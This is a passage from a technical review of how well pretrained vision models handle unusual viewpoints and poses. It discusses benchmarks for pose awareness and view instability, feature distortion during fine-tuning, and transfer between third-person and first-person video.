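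More recent evidence on video is less encouraging. *The Diashow Paradox* (2025) compared models pretrained on images with models pretrained on video and found no consistent advantage for video on tasks that need 3D understanding. The study offers two hypotheses for this, that video datasets need to be better and that pretraining on video is complex. Video can show an object from different angles, which crops of a single image cannot, but a model pretrained on video has not necessarily learned more about 3D shape.

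### Invariance and pose awareness

A feature function h is invariant to a transformation t if h(t(x)) = h(x) for every image x. Viewpoint invariance helps with naming objects, since a mug has the same name from any side. But a robot that has to grasp the mug by its handle needs features that change with the mug's orientation, because perfectly viewpoint-invariant features contain no information about pose. Yeasmin and colleagues call features pose-aware if they are more similar for similar poses than for very different ones.

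Features can serve both purposes if they are not perfectly invariant. Suppose a network describes a mug turned by an angle θ with three numbers, (3, cos θ, sin θ), where the 3 means "mug". The usual measure of similarity between two feature lists is the cosine of the angle between them. For two views that differ by an angle Δ, it is

similarity = (9 + cos Δ) / 10

Suppose a model represents a mug with three numbers, where the first is always 3 and the other two are the cosine and sine of the viewing angle. The cosine similarity between two views is then 1 if they are identical, 0.9 if they are a quarter turn apart and 0.8 if they are a half turn apart. A linear layer can identify the mug from the first number alone, and a robot controller can use the other two to find the viewing angle. The features change little with viewpoint, yet sorting the views by their similarity to a starting view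 puts them in order of how far they are turned from it. A test that measures the size of the change and a test that checks the order can therefore rank the same models differently.

### Features under small camera movements

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how much the features of nine pretrained models change when the camera moves slightly. Their ABO images show 8,200 household products, each rendered every five degrees around a full circle, and their CO3D images come from videos people filmed while walking around real objects from 50 categories.

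The instability of a view v is the average distance between its features and those of the n views close to it:

instability(v) = (1/n) Σ [1 − similarity(f(v), f(u))]

where f gives the features, similarity is the cosine measure above and the sum runs over the neighbouring views u. If a view has two neighbours, with similarities of 0.98 and 0.90, its instability is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues marked a view as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and image set. This definition makes about 3% of views unstable for every model, so the number of unstable views can't be used to compare how stable the models are. Models can still differ in which views are unstable.

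A clustering algorithm then divided each model's unstable views into two groups. One is mainly accidental views, where the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its 3D shape. For instance, a painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin line. The other group includes backs of objects, upside-down objects and blurred frames. Michalkiewicz and colleagues called these out-of-distribution views in their preprint and "other" viewpoints in the version published in 2025. The newer name is safer because they found the group by clustering features, not by counting how often such views occur in the training data.

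The division of unstable views into "accidental" and "other" is also rough. When one person labelled 2,000 ABO views as accidental or not, the models' accidental groups matched those labels 78.3% of the time on average. Counting all unstable views as accidental raised the agreement to 89.8%, so the "other" group apparently includes many views that a person would call accidental.

To compare two models, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the number of views that both classified in a group by the number that at least one classified there. This overlap was between 0.34 and 0.83 for accidental views and between 0.02 and 0.28 for other unstable views. Accidental views depend on the object's shape and the camera's position, which are the same for every model, while other unstable views vary with the model and its training. The overlap for stable views was 0.98 or higher, but two models that each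 classified a random 97% of views as stable would have an overlap of 0.94.

Under linear evaluation, all nine models were less accurate on their unstable views. On ABO, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 95.3% on stable views to 72.2% on accidental views and 76.4% on other unstable views. These figures are better evidence for comparing views within one model than for comparing models, since each model's unstable views are a different set of images.

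CLIP can also name an object without a new layer, by comparing the image with the text of each category name. This method ranked the correct name first for only 0.84% of accidental ABO views and in the top five for 3%. A linear layer on the same model's features classified 63.2% of accidental views correctly, so the features must have retained much of the information needed, even though comparing them with text failed. However, the linear layer had the advantage of training on other products from the same catalogue, probably including some seen edge-on.

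### Segmenting objects from new angles

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* tests whether features of small image patches still match when the camera moves a long way. It uses Hummingbird, which segments images without training a new layer. Hummingbird stores patch features from known views, each with a label such as "sofa" or "background". It then labels each patch in a new view by combining the labels of the 30 most similar stored patches.

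The score is mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true area divided by the number in at least one of them, averaged over 15 object classes and the background. A perfect segmentation scores 1.

The images come from MVImgNet, a large collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides. The benchmark uses one frame of each object at every 15 degrees from 0 to 90, counting from the first frame. A large angle is therefore a large distance from wherever the filming began, and not necessarily an unusual view of the object. There are four levels of difficulty:

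- **Easy:** the memory holds views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees.
- **Medium:** it holds views at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.
- **Hard:** it holds views at 0 and 90 degrees.
- **Extreme:** it holds only the view at 0 degrees.

At each level, the model must segment the views at the remaining angles. DINOv3 scored highest at every level, falling from 0.809 on Easy to 0.773 on Extreme. DINOv2 fell by almost the same amount, from 0.763 to 0.728. The original DINO beat DINOv2 on Easy, at 0.782, but dropped to 0.686 on Extreme, below both DINOv2 and CLIP (0.701). The choice between DINO and DINOv2 would thus depend on how many views of each object are available.

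TIPS, a model pretrained on images and text, lost the most, falling from 0.667 to 0.462. It was also the only model to lose more than a tenth of its 0-degree score in a single 15-degree step when only the 0-degree view was in memory. The other models declined more gradually, although C-RADIOv2, which learned from several existing models, came close to losing a tenth in one step.

The memory and the test frames show the same objects in the same places, so matching textures or backgrounds may explain part of the success. The study raises this possibility for durians, which were easy to segment from new angles and often lay in front of distinctive curtains. Thin objects were harder to segment, and on Extreme, DINOv3 was among the worst models for coat racks and guitar stands despite leading overall. Scores for beds are less reliable because some reference outlines left out parts of the bed.

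### Ranking 162 views by pose

PoseBench tests whether features put views in the right order. Yeasmin and colleagues used 125 objects, from toys to industrial parts, each rendered in 162 known orientations. For each of 31 pretrained models from ten families, they ranked an object's renders by how similar their features were to those of a query image. The query was either another render of the same object or one of about 20,000 crops from real photographs. To measure similarity, they removed the background from the features, matched each patch in the query to the closest patch in a render, and averaged the matches that were similar enough.

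If a model is pose-aware, the top renders should show the object in nearly the same orientation as the query. Each render has a relevance of 1 minus its angle from the query divided by 180 degrees, so a perfect match counts as 1 and a half turn as 0. The main score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives more weight to the top of the ranking:

DCG = Σ relevance(i) / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ranking)

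The sum runs over places i = 1 to 5. With only three places, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If the top three renders are off by 18, 90 and 36 degrees, their relevances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the DCG is 0.9 + 0.32 + 0.4 = 1.62. If the best available renders were off by 18, 36 and 36 degrees, the highest possible DCG would be 1.80 and the nDCG would be 1.62/1.80 = 0.90.

A score of 0.90 can therefore include a render that is wrong by a quarter turn. For an object without symmetry, choosing renders at random would still score about 0.3 or more, because two random orientations differ by about 126 degrees on average.

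At the last layer, DINOv2 models averaged 0.932 when the query was a render and 0.736 when it was a photograph. CLIP models fell further, from 0.904 to 0.634. These figures include a smoothing step that mixes each render's score with those of renders in similar poses, which raised the average by 0.010 to 0.015. On average across the benchmark, 6% of the top five renders were more than 90 degrees off when the query was a render, compared with 43% when it was a photograph.

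Factors other than viewpoint also contributed to this drop. The candidates were always renders, so with photographs the model also had to match real surfaces to simulated ones, often with part of the object hidden. The photograph's features may still contain pose information that is hard to compare with a render's features.

The best layer also depended on the type of query. For renders it was usually about 45% of the way through the network, and for photographs it was more often at about 70% or at the end. At their best layers, DINOv3-Small scored 0.777 on photographs and DINOv2-Giant, which has about 50 times as many weights (1.1 billion against 21 million), scored 0.771. The differences between the leading models were not statistically significant, so the result is better evidence that size brought no measurable advantage here than that the smaller model is superior.

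Averages also hide large differences between objects. A large MAE model ranked only about 13th on average but was best for 30 of the 125 objects on photographs, more than any other model. Choosing the best model for each object would have raised the average score by 0.066. For a robot that handles one known part, a test on that part is likely to be more informative than the overall ranking.

### Where the rankings disagree

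The table compares six kinds of model across the tests. The first column gives linear-evaluation accuracy on ABO for stable, other unstable and accidental views. Models in the same row have the same name but sometimes differ in size. A dash means the test did not include that model.

| Model | Michalkiewicz and colleagues: naming (%) | Hummingbird: Easy / Extreme | Yeasmin and colleagues: renders / photographs |
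|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6 / 74.0 / 63.2 | 0.755 / 0.701 | 0.904 / 0.634 |
| DINO | 92.4 / 78.4 / 69.4 | 0.782 / 0.686 | 0.918 / 0.626 |
| DINOv2 | 95.3 / 76.4 / 72.2 | 0.763 / 0.728 | 0.932 / 0.736 |
| DINOv3 | – | 0.809 / 0.773 | 0.912 / 0.692 |
| MAE | 94.0 / 89.7 / 70.9 | – | 0.925 / 0.713 |
| DeiT III (supervised) | 91.4 / 73.0 / 63.8 | – | 0.879 / 0.524 |

DINOv3 scores higher than DINOv2 in segmentation but lower in the pose test at the last layer. The pose ranking depends on the layer, since DINOv3-Small scored highest on photographs when each model used its best layer. The pose scores also average over all the sizes in a family, while the segmentation test used one size of each model.

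Models trained to match different crops are among the most pose-aware, possibly because two crops of one photograph show the object from the same side, so matching them doesn't directly train the network to discard the object's orientation. Training on labels does, and DeiT III and the other supervised family had two of the four lowest scores on renders. MAE's high score also fits this explanation, since reconstructing pixels requires information about where the object's parts are.

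BEiT and EVA-02 complicate this explanation because both reconstruct hidden patches but scored only 0.867 and 0.851 on renders, below CLIP. Their more abstract targets may require less spatial detail than pixels do. Yeasmin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in training data, computing budget and image alterations, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

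Pose awareness also doesn't predict how well a model names objects from difficult views. DINOv2 and MAE have similar pose scores, but on ABO, DINOv2's accuracy dropped 18.9 points from stable to other unstable views, while MAE's dropped 4.3. The drop also varies with the image set, as CLIP lost 15.7 points on ABO but only 3.6 on CO3D.

The results of the two tests differ most for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. A linear layer on SigLIP features reached 99.1% on the other unstable views in CO3D, the best result of the nine models, while SigLIP's successor, SigLIP2, had the lowest segmentation score on Easy, at 0.564. The tests used different versions and sizes of the model. They also differ in what they require, since naming an object takes one good description of the whole image, and outlining it takes patch features that still match from another angle.

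### From frozen features to fine-tuned models

All three tests keep the pretrained weights frozen, and Newell and Deng found that even linear evaluation did not predict results after fine-tuning. The mug example shows how a test on frozen features could be misleading. Suppose the network records orientation much more faintly, as (3, 0.1 cos θ, 0.1 sin θ). The front and back of the mug then have a similarity of 0.998, and a slight change in the light could put the views in the wrong order. The model would do badly in a test of pose ranking even though its features contain the orientation. Fine-tuning on labelled poses could amplify the last two numbers and make the model useful for grasping.

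Conversely, a pose-aware model may lose some of its pose information when fine-tuned to name objects, because that task doesn't require it. Fine-tuning can also use the middle layers that did best on renders, but a last-layer score doesn't measure those layers.

The scores also do not measure the mismatch loss defined earlier, because the models differ in their pretraining data and none of the tests compares a model with one pretrained on the task's own views. A low score may reflect views missing from the pretraining data, an unhelpful pretraining objective or less training.

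Fine-tuning all 31 PoseBench models on the same pose-estimation task, with several amounts of labelled data, would test directly whether their ranking stays the same. For now, the frozen scores are most useful for systems that also use frozen features, such as those that estimate an object's pose by comparing a photograph with rendered views.

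## Fine-tuning on common views and testing on unusual ones

A model fine-tuned on ordinary photographs usually does well on more photographs of the same kind, but it may fail when an object lies on its side or the camera looks down on it. This drop in performance is the test-shift gap from the first section. Changes of pose cause some of the largest gaps in object recognition, and fine-tuning does little to reduce them unless the fine-tuning images include varied poses.

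### Eleven models and five factors

In the 2022 study introduced in the first section, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on objects in a canonical setting and then changed one factor at a time. They rendered 3D models of 50 objects from each of 54 classes in front of real photographs. The five factors were the object's pose, its position in the picture, its size, the colour of the light and the background. The background was one of 25 photographs of sky, water, cities, homes or grass.

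The eleven pretrained models included CLIP, MAE and SimCLR. Several others were pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.2 million images) or ImageNet-21k (14 million). The table gives averages over all eleven. Its last two columns show the average canonical accuracy from the first section minus each gap.

| Factor changed | Gap, linear evaluation (points) | Gap, fine-tuning (points) | Accuracy after the change, linear evaluation (%) | Accuracy after the change, fine-tuning (%) |
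|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 | 30.2 | 32.7 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 | 46.1 | 60.6 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 | 49.6 | 62.5 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 | 66.5 | 76.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 | 70.2 | 79.5 |

Pose caused the largest gap for every model under both methods. After fine-tuning, the pose gap was between 46.4 and 56.4 points for all eleven models, while the background gap ranged from 9.8 to 44.7. Some models therefore handled new backgrounds much better than average, but none handled new poses well. More pretraining data helped only a little. Four kinds of model came in two versions, one pretrained on each ImageNet collection, and the larger collection reduced their average pose gap after fine-tuning from 50.4 to 47.7 points.

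Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the order of the factors depends on how easily changes to an image's pixels can imitate them. A random colour shift in training resembles coloured light, and moving the whole picture sideways resembles moving the object, so a network can learn to ignore both. But altering a single picture can't reveal an object's hidden sides, as the last section explained.

The results for MAE fit this hypothesis. MAE has to reproduce the colours and positions in its training images, so its objective doesn't reward ignoring them. After fine-tuning, its gaps were 17.7 points for position and 14.6 for lighting colour, compared with at most 8.3 and 4.1 for the other models. However, the study did not vary the alterations used in pretraining to test the hypothesis. The hypothesis explains the background gap less well, since pasting an object onto a new background requires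 only the object's outline and no 3D rotation.

### Why the pose gap widened

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 10.5 points in the canonical setting, 14.5 on new backgrounds, 12.9 at new sizes, and only 2.5 on new poses. The gap from canonical accuracy therefore narrowed for backgrounds and sizes but widened by 8 points for poses.

One likely reason is that a chair against a new background still shows the side that the network learned to recognise. Better features for that side improve accuracy on both backgrounds. If the chair turns round, much of what the network learned about its front no longer applies.

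Accuracy on new poses fell for three of the eleven models, which the averages don't show. The largest drop was from 35.1% to 30.3%, for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k. All three models were pretrained using labels.

The small increase in the average gap over all five factors, described in the first section, is due to one model, MAE. With linear evaluation, MAE recognised only 21.1% of objects even in the canonical setting, so its gap could not exceed 21.1 points. Fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 73.3% and MAE's average gap from 7.2 to 30.5 points. For the other ten models, the average gap shrank from 21.0 to 19.4 points, although their pose gap widened from 44.9 to 49.9 points. These results support the claim that fine-tuning widens the pose gap, but not the broader claim that it hurts robustness.

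### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can also widen a gap by lowering accuracy on the unusual images. The usual explanation, mentioned in the first section, is the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described in 2022. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) summarises their explanation that an untrained output layer can cause fine-tuning to change the pretrained network needlessly and erase useful features.

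A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it describes a mug with a single feature, which equals b₁ for the common view and b₂ for an unusual view. The output layer multiplies this feature by v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the correct output for both views is 2. The training images show only the common view, so training reduces the squared error

(v × b₁ − 2)²

In linear evaluation, only v can change. It rises to 2, which makes the output correct for both views because pretraining had already given them the same feature.

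In fine-tuning, b₁ can change as well. If the new output layer starts at v = 0, the process goes as follows:

1. The output is 0 and should be 2, so training increases v.
2. Once v is above 0, increasing b₁ also reduces the error, so training changes the feature for the common view.
3. Each small step changes v in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to v. As a result, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1.
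4. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, which happens at about b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25.

The output for the common view is now correct. But b₂ never appeared in the error, so it is still 1, and the output for the unusual view is 1.25 instead of 2. The output layer has adapted to a feature that changed only for the common view.

Kumar and colleagues' remedy, LP-FT, trains the output layer on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first stage sets v to 2. No error remains, so the second stage changes nothing and both outputs stay correct.

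Real networks use many of the same weights for every view, so fine-tuning on common views would also change the features of unusual ones. The example also assumes that the pretrained features were already good for the unusual view. That doesn't fit Ibrahim and colleagues' pose results well, because linear evaluation, which doesn't change the features, reached only 30.2% on turned objects. Distortion can't explain most of a gap that exists before fine-tuning. It is a more plausible explanation when a pretrained model does well on unusual images and then gets worse on them after fine-tuning.

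### Accuracy lost after fine-tuning

Some models pretrained on very large collections lose a great deal of accuracy in this way. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, used eight image sets that share ImageNet's categories but differ from its photographs, including sketches, cartoons and blurred or noisy pictures. One of them is ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. They fine-tuned each model on one set, tested it on the other seven and repeated this for every set. The score is the average change in accuracy on the sets that the model did not train on:

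change for set i = average over the other sets j of [accuracy on j after fine-tuning on i − accuracy on j before]

For example, if there were only two other sets, a drop from 60% to 55% on one and a rise from 40% to 43% on the other would give a score of −1 point. The table shows this score averaged over all eight fine-tuning sets for one size of vision transformer, a common type of network.

| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning | LP-FT | Linear evaluation |
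|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | +1.3 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| OpenAI's 400 million images with captions | −38.0 | −36.9 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion images with captions | −38.1 | −37.1 | −2.0 |

The models with the most pretraining data had the highest accuracy before fine-tuning and the lowest after it. Linear evaluation, which trains only the output layer, avoided nearly all of this loss, which shows that the loss came from changing the pretrained weights. An untrained output layer can't be the main cause, because LP-FT, which trains that layer before fine-tuning the whole model, recovered only about a point. Hwang and colleagues had also already trained every model on ImageNet-1K so that they could use its classifier, so fine-tuning did not start from an untrained output layer.

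Hwang and colleagues found that the size of the fine-tuning set matters a great deal. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on only a few images per ImageNet category, accuracy fell on both ImageNet and the other test sets, and changing the learning rate or training length did not prevent this. The amount of pretraining data also seems to matter. In a separate comparison of CLIP models built on ResNet-50, OpenAI's version lost 24.1 points, while versions pretrained on 12 million and 15 million images lost 7.1 and 2.6. They do not explain the cause.

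These averages cover many kinds of shift, so they don't isolate the accuracy lost on unusual views. The ObjectNet figures from before and after training may also come from slightly different tests. Linear evaluation on ImageNet-V2, a set of ordinary photographs, changed the ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on six of the other sets by less than a point but apparently raised its ObjectNet accuracy from 25.7% to 33.1%. Training an output layer on ordinary photographs is unlikely to help only with ObjectNet. If the tests did differ, the small gains in the table are partly an artefact, but the losses of 38 points are much too large to explain this way.

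Fine-tuning on ObjectNet gives some indication of how much accuracy a model loses on common views when it learns unusual ones. The ImageNet-1K model's accuracy on ImageNet fell modestly, from 79.2% to 74.4%. Because the model had already learned ImageNet, this result measures how much it retained. A model trained only on ObjectNet might do far worse on ordinary photographs.

### How many poses the training images must show

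Ibrahim and colleagues also tested how much variation in the training images closes the gap. They first varied a share of every object's images. Results improved for every factor, but pose and size still had large gaps even when they varied half of the images. In a harder test, they varied only some of the objects and showed the rest in the canonical setting. The table gives the pose results for this test after fine-tuning, averaged over the eleven models.

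| Training objects shown in varied poses | Canonical pose (%) | Other poses (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
| 5% | 86.2 | 35.5 | 50.7 |
| 25% | 82.7 | 57.5 | 25.1 |
| 50% | 81.1 | 63.8 | 17.4 |
| 75% | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 72.8 | 68.7 | 4.0 |

Most of the improvement on other poses came from varying the pose of the first quarter of the objects. After that, the gap between canonical and other poses kept shrinking, partly because accuracy on the canonical pose fell. As the share of varied objects rose from 50% to 95%, accuracy on other poses rose by 5 points while accuracy on the canonical pose fell by 8. The canonical figures are also less precise. Nearly all the individual scores are multiples of 1.85 points, so the canonical test set probably had only 54 images.

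Varied training images also made fine-tuning much more useful. Its lead over linear evaluation on new poses grew from only 2.5 points with no varied objects to about 14 points (68.7% against 55.0%) with 95% of the objects varied. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a network to recognise turned objects if the training images show enough of them.

A small amount of variation can reduce accuracy on new positions, which fell from 76% with no variation to about 45% when 5% of the objects appeared in varied positions. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but an imbalance between objects may also have contributed. If each varied object supplied all 101 of its images and each of the others supplied one, 5% of the objects would make up 84% of the training set, and the network would learn mostly about those few.

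Varying one factor sometimes helped with another, but varying a single other factor helped little with pose. When all five factors varied together, pose improved more than any other factor. Photographing objects with more varied backgrounds and lighting is therefore not a good substitute for photographing them from more sides.

### Poses shown only for some classes

A training set may contain unusual poses for some classes but not for others. To study this case, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied one factor for half of the objects in each. The other 27 classes appeared only in the canonical setting. When the factor was pose, performance on the two groups differed by 60 points after fine-tuning. Among the classes without variation, only those very similar to a varied class benefited.

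The differences for the other factors were nearly as large, ranging from 46 points for position to 50 for lighting colour. The lighting result is surprising, because changing the colour caused a drop of only 3 points when no training object had varied lighting, so the colour of the light alone can't have made the objects so hard to recognise.

A likely explanation is that the network learned a shortcut. If only 27 classes appeared under red light in training, red light is evidence that an object belongs to one of them. A network that uses this clue will do well in training but misclassify objects from the other 27 classes when they appear under red light. Likewise, if chairs are always upright but cars appear at every angle, an unusual angle is evidence against "chair". Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by checking whether the wrong answers were mostly classes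 that had varied in training.

Madan and colleagues studied a related problem in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. For example, a network may have seen cars from the front and chairs from behind, and then have to recognise a chair from the front. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Madan and colleagues found that networks did better on new combinations when training included more combinations, and that separate networks for category and viewpoint did better than a single shared one.

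The two results are compatible. In the experiment with 27 varied classes, half of the classes had no unusual poses, so pose was a strong clue to the class. Spreading more combinations across the classes would make it a weaker clue. This suggests that collecting training images with a few unusual views of every class may help more than collecting many unusual views of half the classes.

### Whether viewpoint or background matters more

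Pose did not have the largest effect in every study. In Tang and Jia's experiment with networks trained from scratch, described in the second section, background mattered more than camera viewpoint. Fixing the camera in one place lowered accuracy by up to 63.0 points, while removing the background from the training images lowered it by 70.0 points, to 17.7%. Fixing the object's surface material lowered accuracy by up to 37.3 points, and fixing the object's distance from the camera lowered it by up to 18.9.

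These figures measure different kinds of change. Tang and Jia fixed the camera but removed the background, so the network never learned to separate an object from the scene behind it. Using the same background photograph in every training image would be a closer equivalent to fixing the camera.

The ranking of factors also depends on the test images. In Tang and Jia's second test, which used objects without backgrounds, the networks trained without backgrounds scored 16.2 points higher than those trained with full variation. Fixing the camera still lowered scores by up to 52.0 points, more than any other factor. Viewpoint was among the most damaging factors in both tests, while background was damaging only in the first.

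In both studies, lighting mattered much less than viewpoint over the ranges tested. Their results for background differ, but so did their training methods and the size of the background change. Pretraining may explain part of the difference in results, since a pretrained network has already learned from objects in many real scenes.

### Current models on photographs and realistic renders

Models have improved since 2022, but unusual views remain difficult. For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered 3D objects in Unreal Engine 5, software for making realistic video games, and varied the surface material, lighting, background, fog and camera position (front, back, left, right and top).

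The table shows the accuracy of the large versions of three recent models and of the older ResNet-50. Leinberger classified each object by a vote among the labelled ImageNet pictures whose features were closest to its own. In the last column, an answer is correct if it falls in the right broad category, such as "bottle" for a beer bottle.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Renders, exact class (%) | Renders, broad category (%) |
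|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 51.3 |
| DINOv2 | 81.1 | 31.6 | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87.5 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 77.5 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 13.4 |

The newer models scored about four times as high as ResNet-50 on the renders, but they still named fewer than 40% of the objects correctly. Leinberger reports that even the DINO models shared a weakness on views from above. The renders' artificial look and their materials and backgrounds, which differ from those in photographs, also contribute to the drop from ImageNet. Some of the errors are fairly minor, since DINOv2 chose the right broad category for more than half of the renders.

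ObjectNet consists of real photographs, so artificial surfaces can't explain the low scores there. But it changes backgrounds along with viewpoints, so the scores don't separate their effects. Scores also depend on the method used to name objects. Using a trained classifier, Hwang and colleagues found that a smaller model from OpenAI scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 50.7% on ObjectNet, a drop of about 35 points. DINOv3 dropped 48 points in Leinberger's test, so the drop is large with either method.

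Leinberger concludes that fine-tuning on labels often destroys the invariance of pretrained features. The accuracy figures support this for DINOv2 but not for CLIP. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the large DINOv2 model's accuracy on the renders fell from 38.6% to 36.1%, while the large CLIP model's rose from 17.4% to 34.4%. CLIP is pretrained to match images to text, so its features may be poorly suited to comparing images with each other until fine-tuning changes them.

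CLIP's improvement seems to conflict with the 38-point losses that Hwang and colleagues measured for models pretrained on captioned images. The size of the fine-tuning set may explain the difference. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training images, and the severe losses occurred when models that had already learned ImageNet were fine-tuned again on a smaller set.

### Whether unusual views are rare in web images

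A plausible explanation for these failures is that web images seldom show objects from unusual angles. People usually photograph a car from the side or the front, and shops photograph products upright. However, none of the studies in this section counted how often each view occurs in a web-scale collection.

A comparison of two CLIP models suggests that a shortage of images does not fully explain the lower accuracy on unusual poses. Ibrahim and colleagues tested both models without fine-tuning, by comparing each image with the class names. The model trained on 400 million images recognised 30.1% of objects in the canonical setting and 16.0% in other poses. The model trained on 2 billion images scored 31.9% and 15.9%. The larger collection probably contained several times as many unusual views, yet accuracy on them did not improve. Accuracy on new backgrounds did improve, from 23.6% to 26.8%.

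The share of unusual views in the training data may matter more than their number, and the captions may matter too. If the caption of an overhead photograph describes the room but not the chair in it, CLIP learns little from the image about what a chair looks like from above.

Work on other kinds of shift supports the idea that captions matter. Teterwak and colleagues studied DomainBed, a group of datasets in which a model trains on several types of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and then faces a type that was missing from its fine-tuning data. For each test image, they computed two scores from a CLIP model before fine-tuning:

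- **Similarity:** how close the image's features are to those of its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images.
- **Alignment:** how close the image's features are to those of a text naming the correct class.

Alignment strongly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning, while similarity predicted it only weakly. So it was not enough for the pretraining data to contain a close match; the model also had to have learned to connect such images with the right word.

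Teterwak and colleagues then split the test images at an alignment score of 0.21. They call images above this value "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining", although the score measures how well the model learned an image, not whether a similar one was in the pretraining data. They discarded images below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text.

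| Method | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood, designed to preserve pretrained knowledge | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test type | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered performance by 7.9 points on the images that CLIP already handled well and by only 1.1 points on the others. This fits the idea that fine-tuning can erase useful features, since CLIP's original features worked better on the first group.

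The 27.6-point difference between the two groups for CLIPood is not entirely due to pretraining. A model trained on the same type of image as the test set still did 15.2 points worse on the poorly aligned group, so those images are probably harder to recognise in any case. Many of them show a small object in a busy scene, such as a car in front of a historic building.

The split does not record the camera angle, so it can't show how many of the difficult images had unusual views. Researchers could compute the same two scores for images with known viewpoints. Low similarity for overhead views would suggest that pretraining lacked such pictures. High similarity with low alignment would suggest that pretraining included them but the model had not learned to connect them with the object's name.

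## Transfer between third-person and first-person video

Researchers often build models for first-person (egocentric) video from models pretrained on third-person (exocentric) video, because far more third-person video exists. The two kinds of video differ in motion, framing and the activities people film, as well as in camera angle, so a loss of accuracy between them is not due to viewpoint alone. In one controlled comparison, pretraining on third-person video worked much better for a first-person task than pretraining on first-person video, probably because the third-person collection was larger and more varied.

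### What changes besides the angle

A tripod camera stays still, unlike a head-mounted one. It shows the person's body and much of the room, but the hands take up few pixels. The two views also leave out different things. A cook's back may block the tripod camera's view of the chopping board, and the board leaves the head camera's view when the cook turns to the fridge.

Third-person and first-person collections also differ in content. In *Ego-Only*, Wang, Singh and Torresani (2023) compared Kinetics-400, a standard set of third-person clips, with Ego4D, a large first-person collection. Kinetics clips typically last about ten seconds and contain little except the labelled action. The Ego4D clips used for finding actions last eight minutes, and about half of the actions in them run for more than ten seconds. Ego4D also contains many household chores that third-person collections rarely show,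 and its labels separate very similar actions, such as wiping a counter and wiping an appliance.

These differences in content don't come from the camera angle, but they can still affect the results. Wang and colleagues pretrained a model only on first-person video. During stretches with no labelled action, it raised fewer false alarms than models pretrained on Kinetics. They suggest that this is because Kinetics clips nearly always show an action. If so, that part of the improvement came from how the videos were trimmed.

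Third-person video includes a range of viewpoints. Cooking videos on YouTube switch between shots of the cook's face and close-ups of the hands, and *Exo2EgoDVC* (Ohkawa, Yagi and colleagues, 2023) treats the close-ups as intermediate between third-person and first-person video. Views from fixed cameras also vary. *ViewBridge* (2025) grades them by difficulty, and the hardest have severe occlusion.

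Recording both views at once removes some of these differences. *Ego-Exo4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2023) contains video of 740 people cooking, repairing bicycles, dancing or playing sport, filmed simultaneously by camera glasses they wore and by four or five tripod cameras. The person, activity and moment are therefore the same in both views, but motion, framing, occlusion and the cameras themselves still differ.

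The more useful view depends on the activity. Grauman and colleagues found that first-person video was more informative for handling small objects, as in cutting carrots, while third-person video had an advantage for steps such as asking someone questions. A test with more object handling and less conversation would therefore make first-person video appear more useful.

### The Charades-Ego comparison

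In *Ego-Exo*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) tested several kinds of pretraining on the same network, a ResNet-50 adapted for video. They fine-tuned each version on first-person videos from Charades-Ego, a dataset of everyday indoor activities in 157 classes.

Their measure was mean average precision (mAP), which suits videos that can contain several activities. For each activity, the model ranks the test videos by how likely they are to show it. For each correct video, one calculates the share of correct videos among those ranked up to and including it. The average of these shares is the average precision for that activity. If the only two correct videos come first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean over all activities, given here in per cent.

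| Pretraining | Pretraining data | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.50 |
| First-person | EPIC-Kitchens-100: 90,000 clips, all in kitchens | 11.73 |
| Third-person | Kinetics-400: about 300,000 videos of 400 kinds of action | 24.69 |
| Third-person with three egocentric auxiliary tasks | Kinetics-400 | 26.23 |

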